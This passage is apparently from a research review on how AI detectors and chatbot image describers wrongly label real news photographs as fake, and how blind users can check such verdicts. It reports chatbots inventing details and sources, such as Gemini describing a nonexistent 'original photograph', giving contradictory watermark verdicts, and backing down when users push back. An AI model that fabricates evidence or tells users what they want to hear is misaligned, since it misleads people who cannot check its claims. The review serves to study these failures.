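These explanations come from companies whose products had just made the mistakes, and NewsGuard did not test them. One simple test would be to save a genuine photograph at several sizes and compression levels and compare the scores. Results from Yang and colleagues suggest that poor image quality alone doesn't explain the errors. Their 450 real images included scans, cropped views and compressed pictures from the web, yet Hive flagged fewer than 1% of them. Three free, open detectors flagged 10.7%, 20.0% and 69.1% of the same images. Detectors can apparently learn to tolerate ordinary losses of quality, and some developers have managed this much better than others. However, the images were of notices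 and receipts, so the results don't show whether the same is true for photographs of smoke and rubble.

Retouching causes another kind of error, in which the detector may correctly find AI-generated pixels in a real photograph. When a user asks a chatbot to brighten a photograph, the chatbot usually generates a new version of the whole picture instead of adjusting the original, so traces of generation can appear even in faces and buildings the user didn't want to change. ScamAI cited such traces to defend its flags on NewsGuard's lightly edited pictures. A filter or light edit that slightly blurred the background seems to have caused Hive's mistake about the café video of Israel's prime minister.

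Blachez and colleagues point out that the industry has no agreed line between a retouched photograph and an AI-generated one, and that the tools don't show how much editing will lead them to label an image "AI-generated". Someone who hears that label therefore can't tell whether AI created the scene or someone brightened the sky in a real photograph.

A multimodal model without a detector also has only the pixels to go on, and it judges them more loosely, by features it learned in training that AI pictures tend to have, such as smooth skin, strange hands and garbled signs. Real photographs can have all of these too, for instance when a hand moves during the exposure or compression smears the lettering on a shopfront. *ThinkFake* (2025) reports that general models of the time, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and o3, failed to tell real images from AI-generated ones. The paper was written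 to promote its own specialised model, and the best general models of 2026 are far better at this, at least with portraits.

How well a model detects fakes depends heavily on the form of the test. *Beyond Generation* (Salamon, Franqueira and Li, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, on 50 real photographs of faces and 350 generated ones. In one experiment the model judged a single picture. In another it saw a real and a generated picture together and had to choose between them, and GPT-5.2 was right up to 97.9% of the time, depending on which generator had made the fakes. With a pair, the model only has to decide which picture looks more artificial, because the test guarantees that one of them is. A person with one news photograph has no such guarantee, and a genuine war photograph may look more artificial than most pictures.

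Salamon and colleagues also discuss the "Clever Hans" effect, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading people's body language. A model can score well by relying on a shortcut, such as a visible logo, and then fail on pictures where the shortcut is missing or misleading. Skewed photo collections are another risk. The collection that supplied the study's real portraits is about 70% white and 4.2% Black, and the researchers warn that such imbalances raise the rate of false alarms for under-represented groups. They picked a balanced set of 50 faces by hand, so their experiment doesn't measure this effect. If it extends to news pictures, a photograph from Gaza or Yemen would be more likely to set off a false alarm than one from Glasgow.

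An obvious remedy would be to flag a picture only when the system is very confident. Yang and colleagues tried this by raising each system's threshold until it flagged no more than 5% of the real images. The detector AI or Not lost little: it still caught 50.4% of the AI-made documents, down from 53.7%. Gemini 3.1 Flash fell from 46.5% to 1.5%, and GPT-4o from 20.7% to zero. The confidence of those two general models hardly separated their correct flags from their false alarms, so an app's maker could not fix the problem by setting a stricter cut-off. (Claude Opus 4.6 was already under the 5% limit and kept its score.)

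By majority vote, the study's human annotators also wrongly flagged 27% of the real images, more than the average model did.

The reasons a model gives for its verdict may not come from the picture at all. Salamon and colleagues cite earlier research in which models justified a verdict with a distortion that wasn't there. *MIC* (2026), which presents a system for explaining how an AI-made image contradicts the claim attached to it, also reports that its system sometimes gave the right verdict but justified it with details that it had made up or that nobody had edited. A sighted person who is told that a rescuer in the photograph has six fingers can check by counting them, which a blind user can't do.

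### What a watermark check can and cannot show

Google's SynthID check looks for a hidden signal instead of judging how artificial a picture seems. If the detector works properly, a positive result shows that a participating company's AI tool made or edited the file.

A photograph edited with AI can still show a real event. Full Fact's *SNP edited image sows confusion online* examines a photograph from a Scottish National Party press call in Edinburgh. In the version that the politician John Swinney shared, the billboard was lighter than in agency pictures, and some of the lettering was garbled. The party said that it had quickly enhanced the billboard because sunlight obscured it, and that the people were "100% real". It did not directly say whether it had used AI. If it had, and the tool had left a watermark, a check would have correctly reported AI editing, but a listener who concluded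 that the press call never took place would have been wrong.

A negative result supports a much weaker conclusion than a positive one. On 7 October 2026 Google opened its detector to the public as a separate website, SynthID.com. *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (Kohli, 2026) presents the site as a way to recognise content from Google's AI and its partners' tools. *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes* (Novak, 2026) lists the partners as OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean company Kakao. Novak uploaded a fake that Grok had generated. The site found no watermark and reported that a partner's AI was "unlikely" to have made the picture, but that another company's tool might have, or a partner's tool before that partner adopted SynthID.

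That answer was correct, but the picture was still fake. Editing can also weaken a watermark, and attackers can remove one, according to research cited by Salamon and colleagues.

Gemini can't find an invisible SynthID watermark just by looking at a picture. In an experiment with Gemini's own images, Salamon and colleagues found that its accuracy in recognising fakes was 10% lower when they carried the watermark than for a clean comparison group. They suggest that watermarking may hide some of the visible flaws that the model relies on. To check for a watermark, Gemini has to call a separate detector, receive the result and report it, and any of these steps can go wrong.

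In July 2026, Lead Stories found that Gemini repeated its first result for later files in the same chat. The fault probably arose between the second step and the third. Schenk noticed it when Gemini gave a result for a video that contradicted its earlier one. In his tests, a graphic after each question indicated that Gemini was contacting a detection tool, but the answer about the second file always repeated the result for the first, even when one was a picture and the other a video. Schenk suspected that the fault came from building the detector into a chatbot, since OpenAI offered its own checker as a standalone page. He advised people to start a new chat for every file until Google fixed the fault.

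An earlier case is harder to explain. In January 2026 the White House's account on X posted a picture of the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong crying during her arrest. Less than an hour before, the homeland security secretary had posted the same scene with Levy Armstrong looking composed. Reporters for The Intercept's *Google's AI Detection Tool Can't Decide* asked Gemini whether SynthID detected Google's AI in the White House picture, and over the course of a day they got three different answers:

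- Gemini first replied that SynthID had found signs of Google's AI in the crying picture and in a cropped copy, and that the composed version appeared to be the original.
- A few hours later it called the crying picture "an authentic photograph", without mentioning SynthID. It also described her as looking stoic, which fits the other version.
- Less than an hour after that, it said that a SynthID analysis showed the picture was not made with Google's AI, and that other companies' tools remained possible.

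The picture was doctored, so the second answer was a missed fake. Either the first answer reported a nonexistent watermark or the third missed a real one, and The Intercept could not establish which. Google's staff failed to reproduce the first result and never explained the discrepancy. The reporters had not kept the exact wording of their question, which made it harder to investigate. The fault Lead Stories later found doesn't fit the first answer, because there Gemini gave different results for files in the same chat. The second answer is the most worrying for a blind user, who would have heard a confident verdict and might not have noticed that the watermark check was missing.

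Gemini can also add invented details to a correct result. Novak gave it an AI-made picture of Donald Trump and the Texas politician Ken Paxton on a golf course with Grimace, a McDonald's mascot. Gemini correctly labelled the image as generated or edited by AI. It then described the "original photograph" of the two men without the mascot, supposedly taken at a Florida golf club in March 2024. Novak couldn't find any such photograph, and Gemini's link led to a picture of the men shaking hands. The detector can't provide a date or location, so the language model must have added them.

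In all of these cases the fault could lie in the chatbot around the detector, but the five politicians' images that Full Fact investigated in October raise the possibility that the detector itself finds watermarks that aren't there. Google's decision to update the tool suggests that at least some of the flags were wrong, but doesn't prove it, because the politicians may not have known of an earlier AI edit. If the detector can make this mistake, a positive result is weaker evidence than fact-checkers have assumed. Even one false result in 10,000 would mean up to 5,000 false results among the 50 million checks that Google had counted by May.

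### Recent events and leading questions

A model's training data stops at a certain date. If the model can't search the web, or searches badly, it has to interpret a picture of a later event using what it learned about earlier ones. The Tow Center's testers saw this with a photograph of Pope Leo XIV from May 2025, the month of his election. Most of the chatbots recognised the Vatican but named one of his predecessors, usually Francis and sometimes Benedict XVI, which led them to the wrong date and photographer. CJR cautiously suggests that this may be because the training data contained far more pictures of the earlier popes, making the chatbots more likely to name them.

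The same imbalance may explain why Grok attributed photographs of hungry children in Gaza to Yemen and Iraq. News outlets had published pictures of the famine in Yemen and of Yazidi refugees for years, so a model could have learned to associate starving or pleading children with those places long before the Gaza photographs existed. xAI has not confirmed this, and a bad search could have produced the same error.

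Gaps in a model's knowledge also make fakes harder to detect. *MIC* includes recent news photographs that the researchers altered with an OpenAI image generator, and spotting the changes requires current knowledge of politics, culture or the event itself. A model without that knowledge can miss a forged detail or mistake a real but unfamiliar one for a forgery.

New reporting helps chatbots assess claims correctly. In Full Fact's chatbot tests, most of the major errors came before the charity had published its article on the claim, possibly because the chatbots could find the article online afterwards. In the first hours of an event, no such article exists. The model's training data contains nothing about the event, and a web search, which should fill that gap, returns little or nothing.

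The user's question can make a model more likely to call a real photograph fake. A model bases its reply on the conversation so far, including the question, and developers train models partly on people's ratings, which tend to reward agreement. The question "Is this fake?" suggests a forgery, and almost any war photograph contains something odd that could be taken as evidence of one. Once a reply has begun with "This appears to be AI-generated", the rest is likely to support that verdict. CJR describes a similar effect in the chatbots' searches, where later steps often built on an early mistake.

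No one appears to have measured how much a leading question raises the rate of false alarms for news photographs. Leading questions can't be the whole explanation, though. The Tow Center's testers asked chatbots to confirm whether each picture was real, which if anything suggests that it is, and every chatbot still called at least one of them AI-generated. An experiment could give a describer the same genuine photographs with three different requests, "Describe this picture", "Is this picture real?" and "This is fake, isn't it?", and count how often it flagged them as fake under each. The first request matters most for description apps. If it produced no flags, false alarms would mainly reach people who already doubted the picture.

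## How can blind users check what a describer tells them?

Blind people catch many of a describer's mistakes, usually because they can touch the object, already know something about it or have someone to ask. All three are harder with a photograph of a distant war. No one appears to have studied how blind people check a describer's claim that a real news photograph is fake, so the evidence comes from research on social media captions, household objects and AI-made posts.

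### Captions that did not fit

In *Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images*, MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues (2017) gave six blind Twitter users 14 tweets whose pictures had computer-written captions. Four of the captions were completely wrong. The researchers had warned the participants that an algorithm wrote the captions and that some would be wrong, and the captions included phrases such as "I'm not really confident, but I think".

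The participants believed many of the wrong captions anyway. In one tweet, Hillary Clinton urged her followers to disprove the claim that "our best days are behind us". The picture showed her walking onto a stage, but the caption described a man doing a skateboard trick at night. One woman explained the mismatch by supposing that the skateboarder was old. She had told the researchers that she only half trusted the captions and normally asked her daughter to look at a picture before sharing it, yet she said she would probably have shared this one.

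In a follow-up experiment, 100 blind and visually impaired people rated captions for ten tweets. Some heard how likely each caption was to be right, and others heard how likely it was to be wrong. The second group was more suspicious of captions that didn't fit the tweet, and no less trusting of those that did. The effect was small. On a three-point scale, their average trust in the ill-fitting captions was 1.8, compared with 2.0 in the first group. The software's confidence was also a poor guide to its accuracy. For example, it labeled an alligator on a golf course a horse with 98% confidence.

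A false claim that a photo is AI-generated may be harder to doubt than a wrong caption. MacLeod's participants had to invent a story to connect the caption to the tweet, and a more far-fetched story might have made them suspicious. A listener who is told "This picture is AI-generated" doesn't have to invent a story, because a forger can attach any picture to any headline. If the description doesn't match the news report, the listener can blame the publisher instead of the describer.

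The describer's tone doesn't help users much in judging whether a description is accurate. Hildebrandt (2026), in *When AI sounds certain, blind users have to trust it*, reports on a test of 13 freely available models. Some of the questions couldn't be answered from the picture alone. Anders Søgaard, one of the lead researchers, said that the models repeatedly gave their most confident answers to the most difficult questions. A participant in the study by Chen and colleagues judged a chart description very reliable because it contained no "perhaps" or "there may be", although it was one of the descriptions with the most factual errors.

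### Checks that work at home

Blind people who use describers regularly have many ways to check them. Alharbi, Lor and colleagues (2024), in *Misfitting With AI*, interviewed 26 blind people who used visual assistance apps daily or weekly. The participants shook cans, compared apps, asked sighted people and looked up brand names. *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (2026) adds scanning a barcode and photographing the same thing several times. The table compares how these checks work at home with how they could work for a news photograph.

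| Check | Example from daily life | For a flagged news photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Touch and hearing | Shaking a can to tell beans from tomatoes | Impossible, because the scene is out of reach |
| Retaking the photograph | Photographing an object several times to see whether the answer changes | Impossible, because the user has only the published picture |
| Prior knowledge | Knowing which tequilas a familiar bar sells | Rarely available for a distant street |
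| A firm fact from elsewhere | Scanning a can's barcode before asking the AI what is inside | The photographer's credit, the caption and any date stored in the file |
| A web search | Looking up an unfamiliar brand | Other outlets' reports of the event |
| A second app or model | Comparing two apps' descriptions of a room | Useful if the models disagree, misleading if they share an error |
| A sighted person | Asking a colleague whether a staff room has a vending machine | Good for comparing pictures, weaker for judging whether one looks artificial |

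These are mostly people's own accounts of what they do when they suspect a mistake. The woman who asked her daughter about pictures also had this habit, but the skateboarder didn't make her suspicious enough to ask.

In *More Than Just Access*, Dey, Saifuzzaman and Akter (2026) interviewed 19 blind and low-vision users of AI tools and found that errors were easiest to catch when people knew the subject. The AI was least trustworthy when they had nothing to compare its answer with, which was often why they had asked it. Some of the people Alharbi and colleagues interviewed avoided using AI for tasks that were hard to check, such as describing pictures, but a blind person who wants to know what a news photograph shows may have no other option.

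A user who cannot retake a news photograph can send the same picture again in a new conversation, or send a screenshot instead of the file. If the answer changes from "fake" to "real", one of the two is wrong. Some chatbots in the Tow Center's test of news photographs contradicted themselves in this way. But getting the same answer twice proves little, because some errors recur. Grok repeated its mistakes about the Gaza photographs a day after it had corrected them.

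Arguing with the describer isn't a reliable check either. One participant in *Misfitting With AI* told Be My AI that it had misread a phone extension, and it apologised. Another asked whether the "hiking pole" in a picture was a white cane, and Be My AI still called it a hiking pole. Chatbots tend to agree with their users, so a describer that withdraws a false alarm when challenged might withdraw a correct warning just as readily.

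### The words around the picture

A news photograph usually comes with text that a screen reader can read, such as a credit, caption, date and article. Blind users can check the description against this text, as they can with the barcode on the can, because it comes from a source other than the describer.

Grok misidentified an Associated Press photograph of a girl in Gaza City as one from Iraq in 2014. A blind reader could have checked this by looking up the credited photographer, Abdel Kareem Hana, and searching for the agency's caption and the rest of the set. If the agency's website works with a screen reader, the reader would need sight only to confirm that another picture in the set shows the same girl.

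The reader is better off starting from the publisher's details than from the describer's, because Grok's wrong answer also named a real photographer and a real event. The reader can then check whether an agency lists that particular picture under the published caption.

Blind users can also check whether the event happened by searching for other outlets' reports. Suppose a describer calls a photograph of a shelled apartment block AI-generated, but a search finds a report from a journalist who visited the building, a hospital's count of the wounded and a resident's description of the explosion. These don't prove that the photograph is genuine, since people do make fake pictures of real attacks. But they give the user good reason to believe the attack happened, which matters more to most people than whether the photograph is genuine.

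Such a search works best for events that several reporters have covered independently. Five websites that run the same agency photograph and text count as one source. In the first hours after an attack, there may be no credit to look up and no other reports. Fact-checkers have the same problem, but they can also compare the picture with street-level images of the place, as Full Fact did for the Glasgow fire.

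Searching also takes a blind person longer. In *Finding the Signal in the Noise* (2026), blind participants described following AI instructions that mentioned a button or menu that didn't exist. They had to go through the interface with a screen reader to be sure it was missing, which a sighted person can often see at a glance. Checking a photograph's history means going through several unfamiliar news sites this way, some of them badly built, to test a single sentence from the describer.

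### Asking several models at once

Comparing apps one at a time is slow, so Chen and colleagues built a prototype that does it automatically. It sent each picture three times each to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. It could then list all nine descriptions or merge them, showing where the models agreed or disagreed and which details came from only one of them.

Fifteen blind and low-vision people tested it on nine pictures that the researchers had chosen for their difficulty. These included maps and charts, badly framed photographs and pictures that raised questions of taste. Each participant got a single description for three pictures, the list for another three and the merged version for the rest. They had up to four minutes per picture to point out anything unreliable, meaning a false claim, a guess or an opinion.

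| | Single description | List of nine | Merged version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of objections per picture | 0.53 | 2.24 | 2.62 |
| False claims and guesses correctly identified | 18 | 69 | 91 |
| Sound claims wrongly doubted | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Perceived reliability, out of 7 | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |

People identified 4.9 times as many unreliable claims with the merged version as with a single description. This main result comes from the first row, which includes mistaken objections and complaints about opinions. The number of false claims and guesses that people correctly identified rose similarly, from 18 to 91.

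Part of the increase is probably because nine descriptions contain more mistakes than one, so there was more to find. But participants didn't just start doubting everything, since 91 of their 104 objections to factual claims were justified with the merged version, compared with 18 of 23 with a single description.

The fall in trust was appropriate for these pictures, since the descriptions contained many errors. But the study doesn't show how far trust would fall if the descriptions were mostly right. Someone who hears several versions of an accurate description might lose confidence in it for no good reason. One participant doubted a correct detail about Romania on a map because only some of the models' descriptions included it.

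The same thing could easily happen with a news photograph. Suppose two models call it AI-generated and a third names the agency, the photographer and the date. A majority vote would label the picture fake, even though the third model may be the only one that found the source, with the other two judging by the picture's look. The third answer deserves more weight if its details hold up. A blind user can check them in the agency's text, and needs to, because chatbots sometimes make up sources.

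None of the nine test pictures was a news photograph. The models also often refused to describe people or described them vaguely, which would have made them less useful for many news pictures. Even so, 14 of the 15 participants preferred several versions of a description to one. When they tried the prototype on their own pictures, most chose something with serious consequences, such as the path of a tornado.

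### When the models share an error

Of the 118 objections to the merged version, 112 came from differences between the descriptions. Comparing descriptions can't expose a mistake that every model makes, and it may make the mistake more convincing. One participant said she felt "pretty secure" about the points the models agreed on.

Models from different companies can make the same mistake. Grok and the French chatbot Le Chat both placed the photograph of Mariam Dawwas, the severely underweight girl in Gaza City, in Yemen. If both were trained on years of pictures of the famine in Yemen, the second answer added little independent evidence. Two apps can also run on the same model. Chen and colleagues note that GPT-4o powered Be My AI at the time of their study, so a user who checked its answer with ChatGPT might have asked the same model twice.

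If three models each wrongly flagged about 10% of genuine photographs, and their errors were independent, all three would flag only about one genuine photograph in 1,000.

Now suppose that one genuine photograph in ten is hard to judge, perhaps because it is full of smoke and heavily compressed. Each model wrongly flags 80% of the hard photographs but only 2% of the others. Each model's overall false alarm rate is still about 10% (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.098). But all three now wrongly flag the same photograph about 5% of the time (0.1 × 0.8³ ≈ 0.05), some 50 times as often as before. A user who got a false alarm from one model and asked the other two would get the same wrong answer from both about half the time.

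These numbers are invented, and no one seems to have measured how often leading models wrongly flag the same news photographs as fake. Disagreement is more informative because at least one model must be wrong, but the user still doesn't know which. Disagreement can also be very common, as it was among the detectors in NewsGuard's test. *Ten simple rules for non-visual, reproducible and accessible bioinformatics* (2026), a guide that covers AI descriptions of scientific figures, recommends comparing different models and asking colleagues, but calls this a workaround that doesn't fully solve the problem.

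### Labels and comments on social media

A blind user might also look for a label from the platform, but none of the 13 blind or low-vision participants in the study by Ide and colleagues noticed the one-line labels on AI-made posts.

The blind and low-vision participants had trouble with the page layout. Screen-reader users often jump from heading to heading, but the labels had no headings. YouTube put its fuller explanation behind a "more" button in the video's description, where only one of the 13 found it. Hashtags that mentioned AI came at the end of the description. When a video started to play, its sound competed with the screen reader's voice, and one participant didn't know which to focus on. The screen reader also couldn't read words that a creator had placed inside the video, such as "AI commercial".

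Sighted people also missed many of the labels, and only one of the 15 found YouTube's hidden explanation. Instagram's phone app alternated the label with the post's location in the same spot, so people who looked at the wrong moment saw only "New York". Better layout would help everyone, but blind users had fewer other clues to rely on.

Six sighted participants checked the comments, one of those clues, without prompting, compared with one blind or low-vision participant. A screen reader usually moves through a page in order, and the comments come near the end. This could matter for a false alarm, because other users are often the first to object. In the case of the girl in Gaza City, Grok corrected itself after users pushed back. But a sighted participant who read the comments on one post found people "arguing back and forth" about whether it was AI-made, without reaching an answer.

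Even an AI label that is easy to find may not help blind users confirm that a photograph is genuine. Many AI-made pictures have no label, so a missing label doesn't show that a photograph is real, and a mistaken label would reinforce a describer's false alarm. Signed provenance data from a camera could directly contradict the false alarm. However, Ide and colleagues note that automatic image descriptions rarely include provenance details and that the main standard relies on a visual "CR" logo to show that these details exist.

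### What sight adds

A blind user who asks a sighted person to check a photograph may still get a wrong answer, because sighted people make many mistakes when they judge by eye. *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, by Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, analysed about 287,000 judgments from more than 12,500 people who took an online quiz. They were right 62% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. In a larger experiment, reported in Kellogg Insight's *Are We Any Good at Spotting AI Fakes?*, more than 50,000 people recognised 76% of AI-made images and 74% of real photographs, which means they took about a quarter of the real photographs for AI.

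The most recent large study, *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026), tested in late 2025 and early 2026 whether people could tell real portraits from ones made with two leading image generators of mid-2025. According to Kim and colleagues, who reanalysed the data, participants correctly identified 85.7% of the real portraits and 84.7% of the AI-made ones. They did worse on ChatGPT's images (80.4%) than on those from Google's Imagen 3 (88.9%). People may do worse with the generators of late 2026, because accuracy in controlled experiments has often fallen towards chance as image quality improved, according to the review in *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May* (2026).

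People also overrate their ability to spot AI-generated faces. ANU's *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (2026) describes an experiment with 125 participants, 36 of whom had an exceptional ability to recognise faces. James Dunn, one of the researchers, said people had been confident they could spot a fake face, but the most advanced systems now made faces that were harder to detect. So a sighted friend who firmly agrees that a picture "looks AI" may have little basis for saying so.

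Training can reduce these errors. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) tested 32 US government analysts before and after a 30-minute lesson. Their accuracy rose from 72% to about 81%, mostly because they got better at recognising real images as real. Accuracy on real images rose by about 14 percentage points, but with so few analysts the true figure could be anywhere from about 1 to 28.

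According to PetaPixel's *A Little Over 50% of People Can Recognize AI Images* (2025), some of the hardest images in the Microsoft quiz were real photographs with unnatural-looking elements. A describer may well flag the same kind of photograph as fake, so a sighted helper could repeat its mistake instead of catching it. On portraits, the best model that Kim and colleagues tested mistook real photographs for fakes far less often than people did. A good model may be a better judge than a friend if the only question is whether a picture looks artificial.

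Sight helps much more with comparisons. When Grok linked to an old broadcast as proof that the video of the bombed school in Minab came from Pakistan, a sighted person could open the link and see that the scenes looked nothing alike. A blind person could ask another describer to compare them, but would have to trust that answer too. A description can also leave out the details that distinguish two places, as happened with the kitchens in Morocco and Ukraine.

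The same applies to a reverse image search. A sighted person can scan a page of thumbnails in seconds, discard those that only look similar and open the oldest real match. A screen-reader user hears the titles of the pages, which may repeat a false claim about the picture, and has to request a description of each result. Sighted people can also match a row of windows or a minaret across several photographs of the same street, as fact-checkers often do to confirm a location.

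Blind users can partly check a video for themselves by listening to it. For *Uncovering Human Traits in Determining Real and Spoofed Audio*, Han, Mitra and Billah (2024) played difficult audio clips to 30 blind and 30 sighted people. Overall, the groups were about equally accurate. Blind listeners were better at recognising ordinary computer speech (91% against 84%), perhaps because they hear it every day, while sighted listeners were better at recognising deepfake voices (71% against 58%). But both groups recognised fewer than 65% of the genuine recordings, so listeners can also mistake real audio for fake.

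A blind person who asks for help with a flagged photograph will therefore learn more from "Do these two pictures show the same building?" than from "Does this look fake to you?" The helper could be a friend or a volunteer on a video call. However, the people Dey and colleagues interviewed used AI for small requests and saved human help for matters such as money, medicine and finding their way. The researchers point out that this approach only works if users can tell in advance which answers will matter. A remark that a news picture is probably AI-generated has no immediate consequences for the listener, so few people are likely to call someone about it.

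## Does a wrong label make people disbelieve true news?

Experiments with the general public suggest that wrong labels can lower people's belief in true news, but that the effect depends on the claim in the label. Labeling a headline "AI-generated" lowered belief by a few percentage points, while a chatbot's verdict that a true story was false lowered it by about 13 points. The participants could see the pictures, and none of the researchers set out to recruit blind people.

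### An "AI-generated" label on a real photograph

Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *Security Benefits and Side Effects of Labeling AI-Generated Images*, came closest to testing false alarms. In April 2025 they showed 24 simulated social media posts, each with a caption and a picture, to 1,354 people in the United States and the EU. Twelve posts used human-made images and 12 used AI-generated ones. In each set, six posts made a true claim and six made a false one.

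One of the true posts had a photograph of cars piled up in a Valencia street after the October 2024 flood. For each post, participants answered a yes-or-no question about the event, in this case whether heavy rain had made cars pile up in the city's streets. They didn't have to say whether the picture was genuine.

The researchers divided the participants into three groups at random:

- The control group saw no labels.
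- The labelling group saw "AI-generated" on every AI-made image and on nothing else.
- The mislabelling group saw wrong labels on a third of the posts. Two of every six AI-made images had no label, and two of every six human-made images had one.

Everyone in the mislabelling group therefore saw two true stories with a false alarm on a genuine photograph.

People relied on the labels to judge claims illustrated with AI-made images, even when some of the labels were wrong. They correctly rejected false claims 84.9% of the time when the image had a label and 82.1% of the time when it didn't. But the label also made them less likely to believe true claims. In the mislabelling group, where some of the AI-made images had lost their labels, people believed the claims more often, whether true or false.

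The evidence on genuine photographs is weaker. The mislabelling group believed true stories with genuine photographs slightly less often than the labelling group did, but a difference at least that large would appear in about 18% of such experiments even if wrong labels had no effect.

The design made an effect hard to find. The comparison covers all six true stories with genuine photographs, but only two of the six had a wrong label, so any drop in belief shrinks to a third of its size in the average. A rough calculation gives an idea of the scale. If each group had about 450 people, and half of them believed a typical story, the test result corresponds to a drop of nearly two percentage points across the six stories, or about five points on the two with wrong labels. The true figure could be anything from a rise of about three points to a drop of about 13. (The calculation treats every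 judgment as independent and assumes that the wrong labels didn't affect the other four stories.)

Höltervennhoff and colleagues nevertheless conclude that users "will not believe wrongly labeled true information". This is a reasonable guess, since people doubted true claims when an AI-made image had a label, but the experiment didn't demonstrate it for genuine photographs.

Participants were also sceptical before they saw any label. The control group accepted only 43% of the true claims and 28% of the false ones. Most of the stories came from fact-checking sites, so many sounded odd, and participants were told to look for false claims. The researchers also cite a review of 67 papers that found people are more likely to doubt true news than to believe false news. A wrong label can lower belief less when people already doubt the story, so it might have a larger effect on an ordinary news report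 from a trusted outlet.

The participants seem to have had trouble noticing the wrong labels. Afterwards, 52.8% of the mislabelling group thought that some human-made images had been wrongly labelled, but so did 48.9% of the labelling group, who had seen only correct labels. The question itself may have given them the idea, but the small gap suggests that they generally distrusted the system rather than remembered particular mistakes. Sandra Höltervennhoff describes the effect of labels in *Transparency Is Not the Same as Truth* (Koltermann, 2026): "People become more cautious, but not necessarily more accurate in their judgments."

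### A chatbot's verdict that a true story is false

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) found a much clearer effect in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*. In their experiment, they showed 40 real political headlines, with pictures, to a representative sample of 2,159 Americans. Half of the headlines were true. Some participants said whether they believed each headline, and others said whether they would share it.

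Within each set, one group saw only the headlines. A second group also saw ChatGPT's assessment under every headline, a third could click to reveal it, and a fourth saw fact checks written by people.

ChatGPT correctly called 18 of the 20 false headlines false and gave uncertain answers about the other two. Of the 20 true headlines, it confirmed three, gave uncertain answers about 13 and wrongly called four false. Belief in those four was 12.75 percentage points lower among people who saw the assessments than among those who saw only the headlines (95% interval about 7 to 19 points).

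The researchers hadn't planned this comparison in advance, although the result held up after they corrected for the number of comparisons they made. The comparison also used only four headlines, and another four might have given a noticeably different figure. But even the lower end of the interval is larger than the effect of an "AI-generated" label in most experiments.

Fact checks written by people instead raised belief in true news by 15.6 points. ChatGPT's assessments did not make people better overall at telling true headlines from false ones, even though the model was right about most of the false ones. It rarely confirmed that a true headline was true, and belief in false headlines rose by about nine points when its assessment was uncertain.

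The 2024 experiment used ChatGPT 3.5, which is long outdated. It often said that an event was possible but that it had no information about whether it had happened. Web search has since reduced this problem. Newer models should give wrong verdicts less often, but people may react to the remaining ones in the same way. A wrong answer from a current chatbot might even be more persuasive, because it is more fluent and the user has seen the chatbot get more things right. But publicity about chatbot errors could also have made people warier. The experiment can't show which effect is stronger.

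ChatGPT also assessed the story, not the picture. In that respect, its verdicts are more like misattributions, which directly contradict the caption, than like "AI-generated" labels. Someone told only that a picture came from an AI tool can still think that the event happened and that an editor illustrated it badly.

### Why the wording matters

In two experiments reported in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024), 4,976 people in the United States and Britain rated headlines written by people or by ChatGPT. In one condition of the first experiment, the researchers labeled half of the human-written headlines "Generated by Artificial Intelligence". This wrong label lowered the headlines' perceived accuracy by 2.11 percentage points and people's willingness to share them by 3.61 points. The effect was about the same for true and false headlines.

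Other participants saw false headlines labeled "False". The label lowered ratings by 9.33 points, compared with 2.66 for the AI label, which suggests that people don't take "AI-generated" to mean "false".

| Experiment | What people read | What it was attached to | Difference in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Höltervennhoff and colleagues | The image is AI-generated | True stories with genuine photographs | About 5 points lower by rough estimate, but compatible with no effect |
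| Altay and Gilardi | The headline is AI-generated | Headlines written by people | 2.11 points lower |
| Altay and Gilardi | The headline is false | False headlines | 9.33 points lower, including willingness to share |
| DeVerna and colleagues | ChatGPT considers the headline false | Four true headlines | 12.75 points lower |

These figures aren't all on the same scale, because Altay and Gilardi averaged ratings from one to six, while the other two teams counted yes-or-no answers. The third row also concerns headlines that really were false. The table therefore suggests that a verdict of "false" does more damage than an AI label, but it is weaker evidence of how much more.

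Other researchers have found similar effects from AI labels on text. In two experiments with 4,034 Americans, published in 2022, Pennycook and co-authors found that people rejected true headlines more often if they thought AI had written them. According to Altay and Gilardi, the effect was between 1.9 and 3.6 points, depending on whether people saw one kind of label or both.

The second experiment by Altay and Gilardi helps explain why people react to AI labels. Some participants got no explanation of what "AI-generated" meant. Others learned that a journalist had written the article and AI had improved its clarity and style, that AI had written a first draft from a journalist's sources, or that AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article. The label lowered ratings only when participants got the last explanation or none. People apparently assumed the most extensive use of AI unless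 told otherwise.

The same assumption could do more damage with photographs, because an entirely AI-generated picture cannot record an event, whereas an AI-written headline can still be accurate. If listeners assume that AI generated the whole picture when a describer mentions AI editing, a correct report of a light edit could cause nearly as much disbelief as a false report that the photograph is AI-generated. No one seems to have tested this with photographs.

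Labeling a message as AI-written doesn't always make it less persuasive. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment in which more than 1,500 Americans read messages about public policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The messages shifted their views by almost ten percentage points on average, whether the label named an AI or a human expert as the author, even though most participants believed the labels. Origin should matter more for a news photograph. Readers can judge a policy argument for themselves, whoever wrote it, but a photograph of a bombed school counts as evidence mainly because a camera was there.

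### Genuine footage that someone calls a deepfake

In *It's Nothing but a Deepfake!*, Hameleers and Marquart (2023) tested the effect of calling a real video fake. Participants watched an authentic political message about the European Green Deal, the EU's climate programme. Some then saw a bogus fact check that labelled the video either as containing misinformation or as a deepfake. The researchers questioned participants twice, three days apart, and 788 took part in the second round.

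The accusations made the video less credible, and the effect was still there three days later. It also appeared when people saw the accusation three days after the video. A describer's false alarm might therefore make users doubt a story they had read days before asking about its picture.

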